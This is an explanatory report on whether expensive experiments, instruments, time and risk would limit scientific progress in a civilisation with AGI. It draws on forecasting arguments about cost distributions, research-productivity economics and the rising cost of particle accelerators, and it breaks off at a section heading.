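# Would costly scientific discoveries limit a civilisation that has AGI?

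## The question and what a bottleneck means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Scientific research consists partly of such work, including thinking of hypotheses, designing tests and interpreting results. Research also requires instruments, materials, energy, laboratory work and time, which intelligence alone can't provide. If AGI makes cognitive work abundant, these other inputs may begin to limit the rate of discovery. How much they would limit it in the long term is an open question.

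Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, asked in *ozziegooen's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, how bottlenecked we would be by "scientific advances that we'll need to then spend significant resources on". He was responding to a talk by Anders Sandberg, for many years a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg has been writing a book, *Grand Futures*, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in introducing its interview with him, says is about what living things might one day accomplish given the laws of physics.

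Gooen tied his question to the larger questions of what AGI will do and what would happen during a long reflection. The long reflection is a proposed period in which a secure civilisation works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued for something like this. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Long reflection*, critics reply that becoming secure would require many of those irreversible steps. The idea is useful here because it describes a civilisation with plenty of time and few emergencies, whose main business is finding things out. If costly science would limit any civilisation, it should limit this one. Much of what it would want to find out is moral philosophy, which needs no costly experiments. But some of it is empirical, since what a civilisation ought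 to do with a distant galaxy depends partly on whether anyone already lives there.

Gooen thought people who picture this future tend to make three assumptions. The first is that there will be decision-relevant unknowns, meaning open questions whose answers would change what a civilisation does. The second is that many of them will be worth working on, meaning the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The third is that the ones worth working on will take between 1 and 99 per cent of our time. He doubted the third because the true costs could span a far wider range.

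Decision-relevant unknowns clearly exist today. Convergence Analysis, a research group, has published a long list of "crucial questions for longtermists" (people who give great weight to effects on the far future). The list concentrates on questions where learning more might change somebody's strategy. It includes how likely it is that the observable universe contains extraterrestrial intelligence, and whether the experiences of digital beings would matter morally. Telescopes can provide evidence on the first. Most of the other entries are forecasts about technology and politics, or judgements about priorities, and hardly any of them require large apparatus. This is only weak evidence that the most important questions can be answered without such apparatus, because Convergence Analysis wanted to help people choose among projects now, and a question that only a planet-sized machine could answer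 would not have helped them.

### Maturity and cost share

The problem is different before and after technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly every capability that physics allows. Before maturity, an unanswered question can prevent a civilisation from developing a medicine or an energy source. After maturity, few capabilities remain to be developed, so answers to the remaining questions would mainly help the civilisation decide how to use the capabilities it has. Gooen's doubt about costs was about what he called the "steady state", which is closer to the situation after maturity.

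Nobody knows how far off maturity is. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on Grand Futures and the Limits of Physics* (2022), Sandberg discussed whether humanity will ever have a completed science and how much of all possible technology it has already invented. A civilisation can be sure that it has reached maturity only if it knows what physics allows, and learning that may itself require costly discoveries.

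Cost share is the cost of answering a question as a fraction of all the civilisation's resources. World output is a little above $100 trillion a year, so a trillion-dollar instrument would have a cost share of just under 1 per cent, measured against one year's output. For an economy a thousand times larger, the share would be under a thousandth of 1 per cent. A price in dollars or joules is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the economy. The share also depends on the period, so the same instrument takes only about a hundredth of 1 per cent of a century of today's output. Gooen's third assumption mentions a share of time, which is different from a share of resources because an experiment can run for fifty years and cost almost nothing.

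### Five things a question can cost

AGI should most directly reduce the cost of thinking. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly alone, on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed very little besides his own thought and other mathematicians' papers. A civilisation with AGI could put a million such workers on a problem if each one were cheap to run, but the definition of AGI covers only ability, not price. An AGI also thinks by computing, so part of the money once spent on researchers would go to chips and electricity instead.

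Computing used for experiments is a separate item. Whether chess is a draw with perfect play is a well-defined question, but the game has something like 10^44 legal positions, and nobody knows how to answer it without searching an enormous number of them. AGI would help by finding better algorithms and designing better chips. That may cut the cost of answering some questions a millionfold, but it may hardly reduce the cost for others if no shortcut exists.

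Discoveries can also require a lot of matter and energy. To study particle collisions at higher energies, physicists have mostly had to build larger machines. The current record-holder, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, is a ring 27 kilometres in circumference. AGI could design and manage such a project and eventually use robots to build it. The price would fall by whatever share had gone to labour. The project would still need steel and energy, although a civilisation with much more industry could spare them more easily.

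A discovery can also take a long time, and more money often can't shorten the wait. For example, directly observing whether a drug taken at forty adds healthy years at eighty takes about forty years. An AGI might propose a blood marker that predicts the outcome early, but someone has to check the marker against people's actual health in later life before trusting it. Waiting can also cause losses. Convergence Analysis lists the question of what fraction of resources a civilisation permanently loses for each year it delays steps such as settling space.

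The fifth cost is risk. The same list includes the question of how tractable and how risky various forms of geoengineering are. Small trials can answer part of it, but a full-scale test of cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere would itself cool the planet, and everyone on Earth would bear the consequences if it went wrong. AGI should improve simulations, which would reduce the danger but couldn't remove it entirely when the test is being run because people doubt the simulations.

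These requirements can be traded for one another, sometimes very favourably. If a physicist suspects that protons decay after 10^34 years on average, she can watch more protons instead of waiting that long. Some 30,000 tonnes of water contain 10^34 protons, which should yield about one decay a year. The drug allows no such trade, because following forty thousand patients for a year reveals nothing directly about anyone's fortieth year of treatment. How much AGI speeds up a given field will depend a good deal on which of these two cases is more typical, because finding such trades takes thinking, which AGI would make abundant.

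### When a cost becomes a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose scarcity sets the pace, so that more of the other inputs adds little. The simplest arithmetic for this comes from computer engineering, where it goes by the name of Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, then the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

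1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking takes half of a project's time and becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes about half as long as before. If thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, the same speedup cuts the project to about a tenth of its original length. Past a certain point, making thinking even faster barely shortens the project.

The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a scenario of this sort. AI models become useful to mathematicians, scientists and engineers for neatly bounded problems, but these are only part of the job, so overall productivity rises only to a limited extent. Biology is a partial exception, with some radically new ways of working, yet large practical effects still take years because of the field's scientific and regulatory complexity. A civilisation can shorten regulatory delays by changing its rules, but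 that won't make cell cultures grow faster. The models in the scenario fall short of AGI, which would take over all of the thinking, but the formula applies to AGI too, with a larger p.

The calculation's weakness is that it holds the mix of tasks fixed. A laboratory with almost unlimited thought available would plan fewer experiments and get more out of each, rather than run today's experiments without the pauses for thought. So if p comes from the way people do research now, the result is better read as a minimum speed-up than as a forecast. Most of the dispute is about how far AGI could exceed that minimum.

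### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that costly science will be a bottleneck after AGI might mean that some scientific questions are costly to answer, that such questions slow progress overall, or that they deserve a large share of resources. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Costly questions almost certainly exist, because anyone can make one up. One example is what a soil sample from a particular planet on the far side of the Milky Way would contain. The round trip to fetch it would take well over a hundred thousand years even at nearly the speed of light, and no amount of intelligence would shorten it.

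Yet medicine and engineering would carry on while the probe was under way, because a question delays only the work that depends on its answer. Costly questions would slow progress as a whole only if a great deal of other work depended on them and there was no way to proceed without the answers. Often there is a way. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics to explain their efficiency. We therefore can't infer much about the speed of progress from the number of expensive questions unless we also know what depends on them.

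The claim about resources is a claim about value, and either it or the claim about speed can be true without the other. The forty-year drug trial could hold medicine back badly while using a trivial share of anyone's budget, because it mostly takes time, and doubling its funding would not produce the answer sooner. Conversely, a civilisation might be about to launch settlement probes at thousands of galaxies, under a plan that would prove disastrous if somebody already lived in them. It might reasonably put a tenth of its resources into telescopes first, even if no other research were waiting for the result.

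The value of information justifies the telescopes. This value is how much better one expects to do by learning an answer before deciding. If the civilisation would launch the same probes whatever the telescopes showed, the value is zero. A costly question that changes no decision is a bottleneck only to satisfying curiosity. A rich civilisation may still care enough about its curiosity to build a gigantic instrument, but how much to spend on it is then a matter of preference.

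One might object that nobody can tell in advance which questions will matter. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud that number theory was useless, but since the 1970s it has protected a large part of the world's encrypted messages. Given what we know today, this seems a good objection. The value of an answer should include the chance that it proves unexpectedly useful, even if people estimate that chance badly. The chance should count for less as a civilisation approaches technological maturity, because there are fewer new capabilities left to find.

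### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody can observe what limits a civilisation with AGI, so the evidence has to be indirect. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *Macrostrategy research*, which covers big-picture research of this type, warns that researchers struggle to check their conclusions against reality because there is little historical precedent and the AI systems in question often don't exist yet. The available evidence includes reasoning about how the costs of answering questions are distributed, the historical record of what discoveries have cost, growth models in which research needs physical inputs, calculated designs for enormous experiments, studies of how far reasoning can replace experiment, and the performance of AI systems that already do science.

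## How likely it is that costs fall in the range that matters

Gooen doubts the third assumption, that worthwhile questions will take between 1 and 99 per cent of our time. His argument doesn't rely on facts about particular experiments. Those two figures differ only by a factor of about 100, but for all we know, a question could require a billionth of the civilisation's resources, or a billion times what it has.

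If so, almost all possible experiments are either trivial, taking less than 0.01 per cent of resources in total, or not worth the resources they take. A worthwhile experiment that takes more than 1 per cent will probably take more than 100 per cent. Gooen concluded that the best strategy might be to do all the easy things and then put a huge amount of resources into one project with a high expected value (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability).

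Sandberg, whose talk prompted the argument, had already used similar reasoning about aliens in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which considers whether we should be surprised to see no other civilisations. In its toy example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it holds none is around 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time.

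The cost of an experiment is also roughly the product of how much equipment each trial needs, how long the trial runs and how many trials it takes to see the effect. So a single best guess about the cost of future science could mislead us just as badly. But the comparison supports Gooen's method more than his conclusion. Sandberg and colleagues could point to chemical models of the origin of life in which the rates vary enormously, but nobody has comparable grounds for saying how widely the costs of answering open questions vary.

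### The argument in numbers

Suppose that a question's cost share could be anything from 10^-20 to 10^10, with every order of magnitude equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). These limits are illustrative and don't come from any published estimate. For a civilisation that uses the whole output of a star like the Sun, the lower limit is about four megawatts, and the upper limit is ten billion times everything the civilisation has.

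The range covers 30 orders of magnitude, two of which lie between 1 and 100 per cent of resources. The probability that a question's cost falls between those limits is therefore 2/30, or about 7 per cent. The probability that it costs less than 1 per cent is 18/30, and the probability that it costs more than 100 per cent is 10/30. If we learn only that a question costs more than 1 per cent, 12 orders of magnitude remain, 10 of them above 100 per cent. The probability that it costs more than 100 per cent is then 10/12, or about 83 per cent. Both of Gooen's main claims hold with these numbers.

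They hold largely because the range is so wide. If costs ranged only from 10^-6 to 10^2, a question would have a one in four chance of falling in the window, and one costing more than 1 per cent would have an even chance of being affordable. The argument therefore depends on extreme cases that nobody has observed.

The closest published precedent for this calculation concerns a single problem. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, assumed that a problem has a threshold D: spending D resources solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. He was interested in cases where we don't know even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, he suggested that no tenfold range should have more than a 30 per cent chance of containing it. For such cases he proposed treating D as log-uniform between a lower limit x and an upper limit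 y, so that the chance of success by the time one has spent z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Every doubling of the resources spent then adds the same amount to the chance of success, which is one percentage point on the illustrative range. A civilisation that spends 1 per cent of its resources on a question has a 60 per cent chance of answering it, and spending the rest raises that only to 67 per cent. If the first 1 per cent has already failed, the chance that spending the other 99 per cent will succeed is 2/12, or about 17 per cent.

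The formula also explains Gooen's remark that a project might be worth pursuing even if its expected cost is 10^10 per cent of the available time, or a hundred million times what the civilisation has. The average cost in the illustrative range is about 1.4 × 10^10 per cent because a few very large costs dominate it, yet half of all questions cost less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. A project with such a high average cost can therefore be worth starting, provided the civilisation can stop if the answer doesn't come early. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that people can make the opposite mistake and greatly overrate a final push if they treat their best guess of the difficulty as certain. With a log-uniform threshold, the difference that a given extra effort makes is inversely proportional to the number of orders of magnitude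 in the range.

### More than one question

A civilisation will have many questions, which makes it much more likely that the cost of at least one falls in the window. If the costs of ten questions are drawn independently from the illustrative range, the chance is 1 − (28/30)^10, or about 50 per cent. With thirty questions, it is about 87 per cent.

Suppose there is exactly one question in each order of magnitude of cost. Answering every question that costs no more than the civilisation's total resources would take, on average, about 43 per cent of those resources. Nine tenths of that would go to the question costing between 10 and 100 per cent, and nearly all the rest to the one costing between 1 and 10 per cent. The other eighteen questions together would take less than half of 1 per cent of the civilisation's resources.

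So Gooen was right that a typical question either takes very few resources or is out of reach, but research as a whole can still fall between those extremes. In this example, a civilisation that answered every question it could would use 43 per cent of its resources, well inside the range that Gooen thought improbable for a single question. His strategy of doing the easy things and then one gigantic project fits the example quite well, except that here the civilisation can finish the project.

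If questions are more plentiful, no single gigantic project dominates spending. With a hundred questions in every order of magnitude of cost, a civilisation that began with the cheapest would run out of resources by the time it reached questions that each cost about 2.3 per cent of its total. Most of its spending would go to about a hundred large projects. With only three questions in the entire range, there would be a more than 80 per cent chance that none of them fell in the window. The outcome depends as much on the number of worthwhile questions as on the spread of their costs, and both are unknown.

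In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt studied a similar case, a research field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude. He assumed that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. If each order of magnitude contains a similar number of problems, solving the problems in one brings similar total benefits to solving those in the one below, but takes ten times the resources. The field's output therefore grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it. In the example with one question per order of magnitude, the civilisation gets 18 of the 20 answers within its reach using under half of 1 per cent of its resources, and the other two take about 43 per cent.

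On those assumptions, costly science would absorb a lot of resources without holding the civilisation back much. The weak point is the assumption about value. If many other answers depended on the two expensive ones, the civilisation might be stuck even with 90 per cent of the knowledge it could afford. Cotton-Barratt wrote only that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes, but not always, bring the biggest benefits.

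He also checked whether the pattern depends on knowing in advance which problems are easy. He imagined 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, and a field that works on all of them equally because it can't tell them apart. The field solves 16 problems after 200 units of effort and 58 after 1,000. At 1,000 units, further effort brings results at about a quarter of the rate at 200 units; with logarithmic returns it would be a fifth. Not knowing the costs therefore makes little difference to the pattern.

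### How much depends on the even spread

The even spread is assumed for convenience, as Cotton-Barratt said of his own version. A different assumption can change the answer slightly or completely.

If a question's cost is the product of many independent factors, the logarithm of that cost is a sum of many independent quantities, so it tends to follow a bell curve. A bell curve with the same centre and standard deviation as the illustrative range gives an 8 per cent chance that the cost falls in the window, instead of 7 per cent. The chance that a question costing more than 1 per cent is out of reach drops from 83 per cent to 77 per cent. These changes are too small to undermine Gooen's argument.

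It does less well under the distribution that Cotton-Barratt described for extreme ignorance. He argued that if we know nothing about a problem's scale except that z resources have failed to solve it, our beliefs about its difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that the problem needs more than k times z is then k^-α, where α determines how quickly the tail thins out. Suppose a civilisation has used 1 per cent of its resources on a question without success. If α is 1, the chance that the question would take more than 100 per cent is only 1 in 100. That chance exceeds one half only if α is below about 0.15, which means a very thick tail.

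Cotton-Barratt saw no way to derive α from first principles and hoped to estimate it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. Such an estimate would test Gooen's second claim better than more reasoning about ignorance. But solved problems are a biased sample, because very hard problems are still unsolved.

Partial knowledge can also put limits on the cost. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a task that a slow, repetitive method is sure to complete at a cost of 100,000. A quicker method might exist, so the cost is uncertain below that figure but can't exceed it. Chess is similar, since searching all its positions would solve it at a cost we can roughly calculate. A task may also have a predictable part that nobody can avoid, which sets a minimum cost. Many questions in mathematics and computing can be settled by exhaustive methods, which rules out the most extreme costs, though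 the limit may still be far above any possible budget.

### Questions that share a difficulty

The 50 per cent figure for ten questions assumes that their costs are unrelated, but they may well rise or fall together. For example, if cheap automated laboratories turn out to be possible, thousands of biological questions will become cheaper to answer at once.

Suppose the ten costs all lie within a band five orders of magnitude wide, which could be anywhere in the illustrative range. The chance that at least one question lands in the window then falls from 50 to about 24 per cent, but when any do, about three of the ten land there on average. Related costs thus make it more likely that a civilisation has no large research projects, and more likely that it has several if it has any. Sharing equipment lowers total spending, since one telescope can serve many questions.

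Shared difficulty also affects how a civilisation should search. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think of new approaches to a problem and then divide effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. When an approach has produced nothing for a while, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

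Wu found that a solver who knows how hard the problem is should never return to an abandoned approach. When the difficulty is unknown, the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, because the failures of other approaches are evidence that the problem is hard, which makes an old approach's failure weaker evidence against it. The solver should also put more and more effort into existing approaches before looking for another.

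Wu's model concerns different approaches to one problem, but a similar ambiguity would affect a civilisation working through a list of questions. Gooen's strategy has a stage for the easy things and a later one for the gigantic project, but the civilisation would not know in advance which questions belong in which stage. It could give every question a tiny budget and keep doubling the budget for those that remain unanswered. Even if each attempt had to start again from nothing, it would spend less than four times the true cost on any question it answered. The easy stage would then have no clear end, because each round would settle some questions that had looked hard.

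### Answers bought in stages

So far, this report has treated a question as out of reach if answering it takes more resources than the civilisation has. This is right for some questions. A collider with too little energy to create a particle won't create a fraction of one. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a proof with 99 of its 100 steps, which is worth far less than the complete proof if nobody finds the last step.

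Measurements are usually less of a problem, because a civilisation can settle for a less precise answer. Where random error is the main difficulty, collecting a hundred times as much data makes a result about ten times as precise. Suppose an answer at full precision would take a hundred times all the civilisation's resources. An answer ten times less precise would take all of its resources, and one a hundred times less precise would take 1 per cent of them. The civilisation could get the roughest answer and then see whether it needed a better one, even though Gooen's argument would class the question as hopeless. If it were choosing which galaxies to settle, for instance, a rough survey might rule out most of the bad choices.

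To work out how such purchases affect the totals, suppose that each tenfold increase in spending, across the whole illustrative range, buys an equally valuable improvement in the answer. The civilisation should stop when spending a little more would be worth less than it costs. That point comes at about 1.4 per cent of its resources for a question whose complete answer would be worth as much as everything the civilisation has, and at about 0.014 per cent for one worth a hundredth as much.

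When research can give partial answers, projects no longer divide into trivial and impossible ones. A civilisation would decide how much to spend by how much the answer is worth, so one very valuable question, or several fairly valuable ones, could take up a few per cent of its resources without any coincidence in the costs. Partial answers seem to me the most serious problem for Gooen's argument, because so much of empirical science consists of them.

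The calculation also assumes that total resources stay fixed. If they grew, each discovery would cost a smaller share of them, but some discoveries could still fall in the range that matters, because questions that were previously too expensive would move into it.

### Whether cheap intelligence matches the difficulty

We have a reason besides ignorance to expect a wide spread. In the podcast interview *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (Hear This Idea, 2023), Sandberg described two possible results of AGI supplying intelligence on demand. If new technology stays about as hard to develop as it is now, a civilisation could advance very quickly to whatever limit exists. If it gets harder, progress might level off despite enormous amounts of AI, computing and experimentation. The outcome depends on how much intelligence we can get cheaply and how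 hard technology is to develop. Sandberg called these "totally independent things" and saw no reason for them to match.

If the resources needed to answer a question are unrelated to the resources a civilisation has, and each could vary over many orders of magnitude, the two would be within a factor of a hundred of each other only by coincidence. This is Gooen's argument with a physical reason behind it. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg also remarked that it is unclear how many good decisions a given amount of intelligence yields, and that having a very smart person order the cargo doesn't make a ship sail faster.

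One objection is that research costs match budgets because of how researchers choose what to work on. They tend to answer cheap questions first, so the cheapest ones left are often close to the limit of what they can afford. A growing civilisation could therefore always face questions that cost about as much as it can afford, even if costs in general were unrelated to its budget. I think this explains why large but affordable projects seem normal to us. It applies less well to Gooen's steady state, in which resources no longer grow and the supply of newly affordable questions runs out. People also don't follow the order of cost very strictly. Sandberg told Hear This Idea that science still has large gaps in quite elementary knowledge, so there may be plenty of easy discoveries that nobody has bothered to make.

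Sandberg also reported a disagreement about whether technology has an end. Toby Ord thought we will probably have discovered every fundamentally new technology by the time we meet aliens. The late Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, thought people could go on combining technologies more or less endlessly. Sandberg said we may be close to the end or only at the start.

If Ord is right, the questions that lead to new capabilities will eventually run out, and a civilisation might be left with the few very expensive ones that Gooen imagined. If Eckersley is right, the limit could instead come from the number of combinations of technologies to test. A thousand technologies can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. If testing each group took only a hundred-millionth of a civilisation's resources, testing all the groups of three would take more than it had. AGI could presumably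 rule out most combinations by reasoning, and the total resources needed would depend on how many it still had to test.

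## What the history of science shows about rising costs

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that major discoveries in natural science keep getting more expensive, and that cleverness alone could not prevent this. According to his thesis of technological escalation, each new level of discovery needs more powerful and more expensive instruments.

### Exploring outward from ordinary conditions

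*Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) compares research to exploring a space whose dimensions are physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and field strength. Humans began near the conditions their senses evolved for, where observation is easy. Once they had found what they could there, they had to study things that were colder, hotter, smaller or faster.

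Rescher assumed that interesting phenomena are at least as common far from ordinary conditions as near them, so there is always more to find. He also thought that instruments come in generations, each roughly ten times better than the last in precision, sensitivity or another respect. Each generation allows a limited number of major findings. After that, repeating old experiments reveals little, and researchers need the next generation, which costs more because it reaches further from ordinary conditions. Each step towards a limit such as absolute zero or the speed of light is also harder than the one before.

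Rescher claims only that the instruments needed for new discoveries get more expensive. Old instruments do get cheaper, as one of his examples shows. Researchers around 1900 used the emanation electroscope to measure how fast a gas loses its radioactivity. By 1949 college students were using it, and later a cheap commercial model began to reach high schools.

Rescher also believed that science had progressed at a constant pace while the resources going into it grew exponentially, according to a note in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981), a review of his work on the philosopher Charles Peirce. He thought progress would slow if those resources stopped growing, and called this "logarithmic retardation".

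A simple version of this idea is that the number of major findings, K, grows with the logarithm of all the resources ever spent, R:

K = k log₁₀ R.

Each tenfold increase in R then adds k findings. A civilisation with a constant yearly budget would make k findings between the end of year 1 and the end of year 10. The next k would take until year 100, and the k after that until year 1,000. Progress would never stop, which is why Rescher, in *Priceless Knowledge?*, could hold that natural science has no theoretical limit and that we are limited by what we can afford.

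Cotton-Barratt's model of a research field also gave logarithmic returns, but it assumed only that problems vary widely in difficulty. Evidence of such returns therefore doesn't show that Rescher was right about the cause.

Two of his assumptions are doubtful. The first is that phenomena are spread evenly. He gave no evidence for this, and in some theories of particle physics there are no new particles to find until energies about a trillion times higher than today's accelerators reach. If one of those theories is right, somewhat larger machines would reveal very little. The second is that a generation of instruments runs out of major findings. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling graphite with adhesive tape, which had been around for decades. The work won them a Nobel Prize. When a type of instrument stops producing major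 findings, it is hard to tell whether there are none left to make with it or people have just stopped having good ideas for using it. AGI could search for such ideas much more thoroughly than people have.

### How economists measured research productivity

Nobody has an agreed way to count major findings. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured something more definite, the growth that research produces. They defined research productivity as

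growth rate / effective number of researchers.

Research productivity is a growth rate, such as that of crop yields or of economic output after allowing for the labour and capital used, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is usually spending on research and development divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. If a fixed number of researchers could keep yields growing by 2 per cent every year, research productivity would be constant.

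Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of around 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), also gives the following estimates for other fields.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
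|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
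| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

According to figures for the whole economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

Cancer research, like cotton, is an exception. The researchers measured the years of life saved by falling cancer death rates for each published clinical trial. This measure rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. This is a crude way to judge research, because many other things affect death rates, but the pattern suggests that discoveries in a young field can get easier before they get harder.

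Bloom and colleagues also estimated how much each gain adds to the difficulty of the next one. For chips, the estimate implies that doubling the number of transistors lowers research productivity by only about 13 per cent, but the number has doubled more than twenty times, so the total decline is large. For the economy as a whole, doubling productivity makes further growth at the same rate about ten times as hard. Research therefore gets harder much faster in some fields than in others, and chips have been one of the easier cases.

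All these results treat a constant percentage improvement as constant progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues accept part of this point and say a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Doubling the transistor count of the first microprocessor, made in 1971, meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a 2014 chip meant adding billions. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold over the period. This absolute measure is more useful for a civilisation that wants to run one particular enormous calculation.

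### What research spending hides

These figures are little help in judging whether instruments are getting more expensive, because they measure research effort as spending divided by a researcher's wage. A laboratory that spends $100 million in a year when that wage is $100,000 counts as 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 100 people and spends the other $90 million on equipment. Bloom and colleagues had good reason to use this measure, since they were testing theories of economic growth. But it combines thinking with physical inputs, and we need to separate the two to know what AGI would change.

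How much AGI would lower the cost of chip research depends on how much of that cost is thinking. Keeping up the old growth rate now takes 18 times the effort it took in the early 1970s. If thinking accounts for half of the cost today and AGI makes it free, keeping up that rate would still take nine times the early-1970s effort. If thinking accounts for 95 per cent, it would take slightly less effort than it did then. The 18-fold increase is compatible with either case.

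Bloom and colleagues measured disease research by the number of publications and trials instead of by spending. That measure leaves out equipment, and a trial of 50 patients counts the same as one of 50,000.

### From the first cyclotron to the Future Circular Collider

In particle physics, we can look directly at the cost of the instruments. An accelerator gives charged particles energy, which physicists measure in electronvolts. Higher energies let them create heavier particles and study smaller distances. Seeing details a tenth the size takes about ten times the energy.

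The first working cyclotron, which Ernest Lawrence and Stanley Livingston built at Berkeley in 1931, was about 11 centimetres across, cost around $25 and reached 80,000 electronvolts. Berkeley's Bevatron cost about $10 million and reached 6.2 billion electronvolts in 1954. The main ring at Fermilab, near Chicago, cost about $245 million and reached 200 billion electronvolts in 1972. The Large Hadron Collider now reaches 6.8 trillion electronvolts in each of its two beams. Building it cost about 5 billion Swiss francs, including staff but not the detectors. CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, avoided the cost of a new tunnel by reusing one it had started digging in 1983 for an earlier collider.

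From 1931 to 1972, the highest beam energy in particle accelerators rose tenfold about every six and a half years. Since then, a tenfold rise has taken more than thirty years.

Adjusted for inflation, the LHC cost roughly 60 times as much as the Bevatron, but its beams have about 1,100 times the energy, so each unit of beam energy cost a little over a twentieth as much. The world economy grew about eightfold between the two machines, so the leading accelerator's cost as a share of world output still rose about sevenfold. The LHC nevertheless cost less than 0.01 per cent of one year's world output.

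The cost per unit of energy fell largely because physicists found better ways to accelerate particles. A cyclotron sends particles across the same electrical gap many times, so Lawrence and Livingston needed less than 2,000 volts to reach 80,000 electronvolts. But the particles spiral outward, so the magnet has to cover the whole disc. A synchrotron keeps them on one circular path by strengthening the magnets as they speed up, so it needs magnets only around the ring. In 1952 physicists worked out how to squeeze the beam with magnets that alternately focus it horizontally and vertically. A narrower beam needs smaller magnets. Brookhaven's 1960 accelerator used this method to reach five times the Bevatron's energy with magnets that weighed less than half as much.

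The gain from colliding two beams is even greater. When a beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. A single beam hitting stationary protons would need about 100,000 TeV to match the LHC's collisions, roughly 15,000 times the energy of either LHC beam.

These savings came mainly from better ideas, and AGI should be able to produce many of those. Physicists already have at least one promising idea, which is to accelerate particles with waves in plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 2019 physicists at Berkeley reported using this method to accelerate electrons to 7.8 billion electronvolts in 20 centimetres. Nobody has yet built a working collider this way.

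The next large project, the Future Circular Collider, relies mostly on a longer ring, which would run for 91 kilometres under France and Switzerland. Super's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) puts its cost at 15 billion Swiss francs and attributes half of the first stage's construction cost to the tunnel. That stage would collide electrons with their antiparticles at up to 0.365 TeV. After about 2070, a second machine in the same tunnel would collide protons at 100 TeV, compared with 13.6 TeV at the LHC. The energy of a proton ring depends on its length and the strength of its magnets. Since the new ring would be a little over three times as long as the LHC, its magnets would have to be about twice as strong to reach that energy.

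The first stage would have much lower collision energy than the LHC, but its collisions would be cleaner, so physicists could measure the Higgs boson, discovered at the LHC in 2012, much more precisely. This fits Rescher's account, because he counted precision among the things that instruments improve. But his thesis is then hard to disprove, since almost any expensive new instrument improves something.

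Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos* reports that builders would have to excavate about 16 million tonnes of material for the collider, which could use as much electricity as a city of 700,000 people.

Europe hasn't yet decided to build it. In May 2026 CERN's Council adopted a strategy that recommends the first stage as the preferred next flagship project, and according to CERN (2026) the Council intends to decide by 2028. The main problem is money. Under the plan described in Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*, member states would pay half the cost, and 4 billion francs still has no source. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has questioned whether the project is affordable, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), which puts the price at €16 billion.

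Yet the whole price is less than 0.02 per cent of one year's world output. The world could afford far more, so the limit on accelerators so far has been what governments are willing to pay. Governments have turned down projects of this size before. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have reached 40 TeV, about three times the LHC's collision energy. American physicists were still sad about the decision years later (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). China has also put off a decision on its own 100-kilometre collider until 2030.

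### Costs that fell

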